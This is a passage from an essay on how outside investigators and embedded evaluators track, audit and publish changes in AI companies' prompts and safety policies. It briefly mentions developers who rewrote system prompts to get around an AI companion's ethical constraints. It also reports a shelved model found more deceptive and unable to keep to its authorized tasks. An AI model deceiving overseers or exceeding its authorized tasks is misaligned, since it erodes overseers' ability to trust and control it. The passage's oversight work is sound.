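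Companies have removed precise limits, such as xAI's MASK threshold and the factor of two in DeepMind's threshold for AI research. But nothing in the record shows that fear of criticism caused those edits, and it would be odd for outsiders to ignore precise promises so that companies keep making them. Gallagher would rather stop companies from writing their own standards, and suggests having them set by a body like the one that sets accounting standards in the United States. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements is a strength because the technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to define the best standards.

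Companies can respond to the study of their software packages by moving instructions onto their servers, which would remove one of the best sources of exact dates. Investigators could still test the model's behavior, but they would learn less about which rule had changed. Outsiders cannot tell how often companies have moved instructions for this reason, because moving them for security or convenience looks the same.

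Copying or publishing a leaked prompt could infringe copyright, disclose a trade secret or break the product's terms of use, depending on the country and on how someone obtained it. Investigators should get legal advice before publishing a long leaked file. Quoting only the relevant passage is usually safer, and it is fairer to the company. If a leaked copy omits a safeguard, the company may be able to correct the record only by revealing more of the prompt. Investigators should therefore use the official text if there is one, and say prominently if there isn't.

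### Confidential review and access from inside

Lin and colleagues propose that companies submit their prompts to independent auditors before deployment, so that the prompts can be checked without being published. The auditors would look for manipulation, conflicts of interest, inadequate safeguards and unfairness. Prompts that met the standard could receive a certificate, and the others would get a detailed report with advice on how to fix them. The public would see only whether a product had a certificate.

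Prompts can matter legally as well as ethically. Lin and colleagues describe a Shanghai case in which a court sentenced two developers to prison after they rewrote system prompts to get around an AI companion's ethical constraints. An auditor with access to each version of the prompts might have caught such a rewrite before it reached users, if the developers submitted the prompt they actually used.

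Keeping up with changes would be the main difficulty. Anthropic updates Claude Code several times a week, so certifying Monday's prompt gives little assurance about Thursday's. The auditors would need to see later edits, or at least be able to check for them. A company could publish the cryptographic hash of each prompt it uses without revealing the text. Anyone could then see whether the prompt had changed since the review. If the company later disclosed the old text, they could also verify that it was the one the auditors had approved. The review would also have to cover instructions the company adds during a conversation.

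Some outside organizations now have access to much more than prompts. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

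In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a publication to be delayed. Spreading the work across four groups reduces dependence on any one group's judgment, but a group allowed to examine only one subject could miss a problem that spans several.

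In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Someone without access to internal data could have compared public documents and found a change in a risk report's wording, but not that the report was wrong about what was happening inside the company.

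Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore had METR's conclusion but couldn't check much of the reasoning behind it. With public artifacts, by contrast, readers can check every quotation but may never learn what staff knew.

Inside access is especially valuable when a company decides not to release something. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

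This may be one of the most important safety decisions of the year, and outsiders had no released model to test. Someone who collected only OpenAI's releases would find GPT-6 Astra followed by GPT-6.2 Astra and might wonder about the missing number, but a gap in numbering isn't evidence of a cancelled release. A public record can also be unfair to companies that hold back, because a model released with weak safeguards leaves plenty to examine, while a decision not to release one may leave no trace unless someone talks to a reporter. An embedded assessor could confirm that the tests took place, what the results were and whether the company applied its usual standard.

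### Publishing a finding

A published finding should quote the old and new wording side by side, with enough of the surrounding text to show what each passage applies to. If it gives only a summary, such as "Larkfield weakened its testing policy", readers have to trust the investigator's interpretation. Zhu ties every claim about a named company to a verbatim quotation and a hashed file, so anyone who disagrees with a judgment can check the passages.

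For each version, the investigator should state who obtained the file, where and when, and whether it is official, archived or leaked, so that readers can easily check its provenance. The investigator should also link to any copy in another archive. Someone who received a document in confidence may have to withhold its source, but should tell readers so and look for independent confirmation.

Confidence should be stated separately for each part of a finding, because an investigator can be certain about an edit and know almost nothing about its effect. A careful notice about Larkfield might read:

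Larkfield promised outside testing "before every release" in its policy of 1 June, but "before major releases" in the copy of 15 June. We have official copies of both and are certain that the wording changed between them. We found no mention of the change in Larkfield's changelog, news posts or release notes, but may have missed one elsewhere. We don't know why Larkfield made the change or whether it has tested fewer models since. Larkfield did not answer our questions of 18 and 22 June.

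Before publication, the investigator should send the company the exact passages and allow enough time for a reply. The reply may show that a rule was moved or that the investigator's copy contains a mistake. It may also be incomplete and need follow-up questions. When The Midas Project asked Google about an updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode in February 2026, a spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older Gemini 3 Pro model applied. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance, and Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

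When The Midas Project asked again, the spokesperson said that Google had done additional safety evaluations. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had probably been running on the new model. That is plausible, but Deep Think gives a model more time to reason, which can also raise its scores, so the inference should stay separate from what Google confirmed. Publishing both of the company's answers in full lets readers judge how consistent they are.

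Mistakes are inevitable, so corrections should be as easy to find as the original claim. Gallagher, for example, gives Grok 4.1 Thinking an "honesty rate" of 49%, just below xAI's threshold, but the comparison makes sense only if 49% is the rate of dishonesty. Zhu keeps a public list of errors, gives each version of the data its own number, and promises to correct any judgment that a company shows to be wrong.

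Fortune corrected the emphasis of its article on GPT-5.3-Codex the day the article was published. It moved OpenAI's denial higher, changed the headline to make clear that the company disputed the allegation, and clarified what OpenAI had meant by the statement in its safety report. A note at the end of the article lists all three edits.
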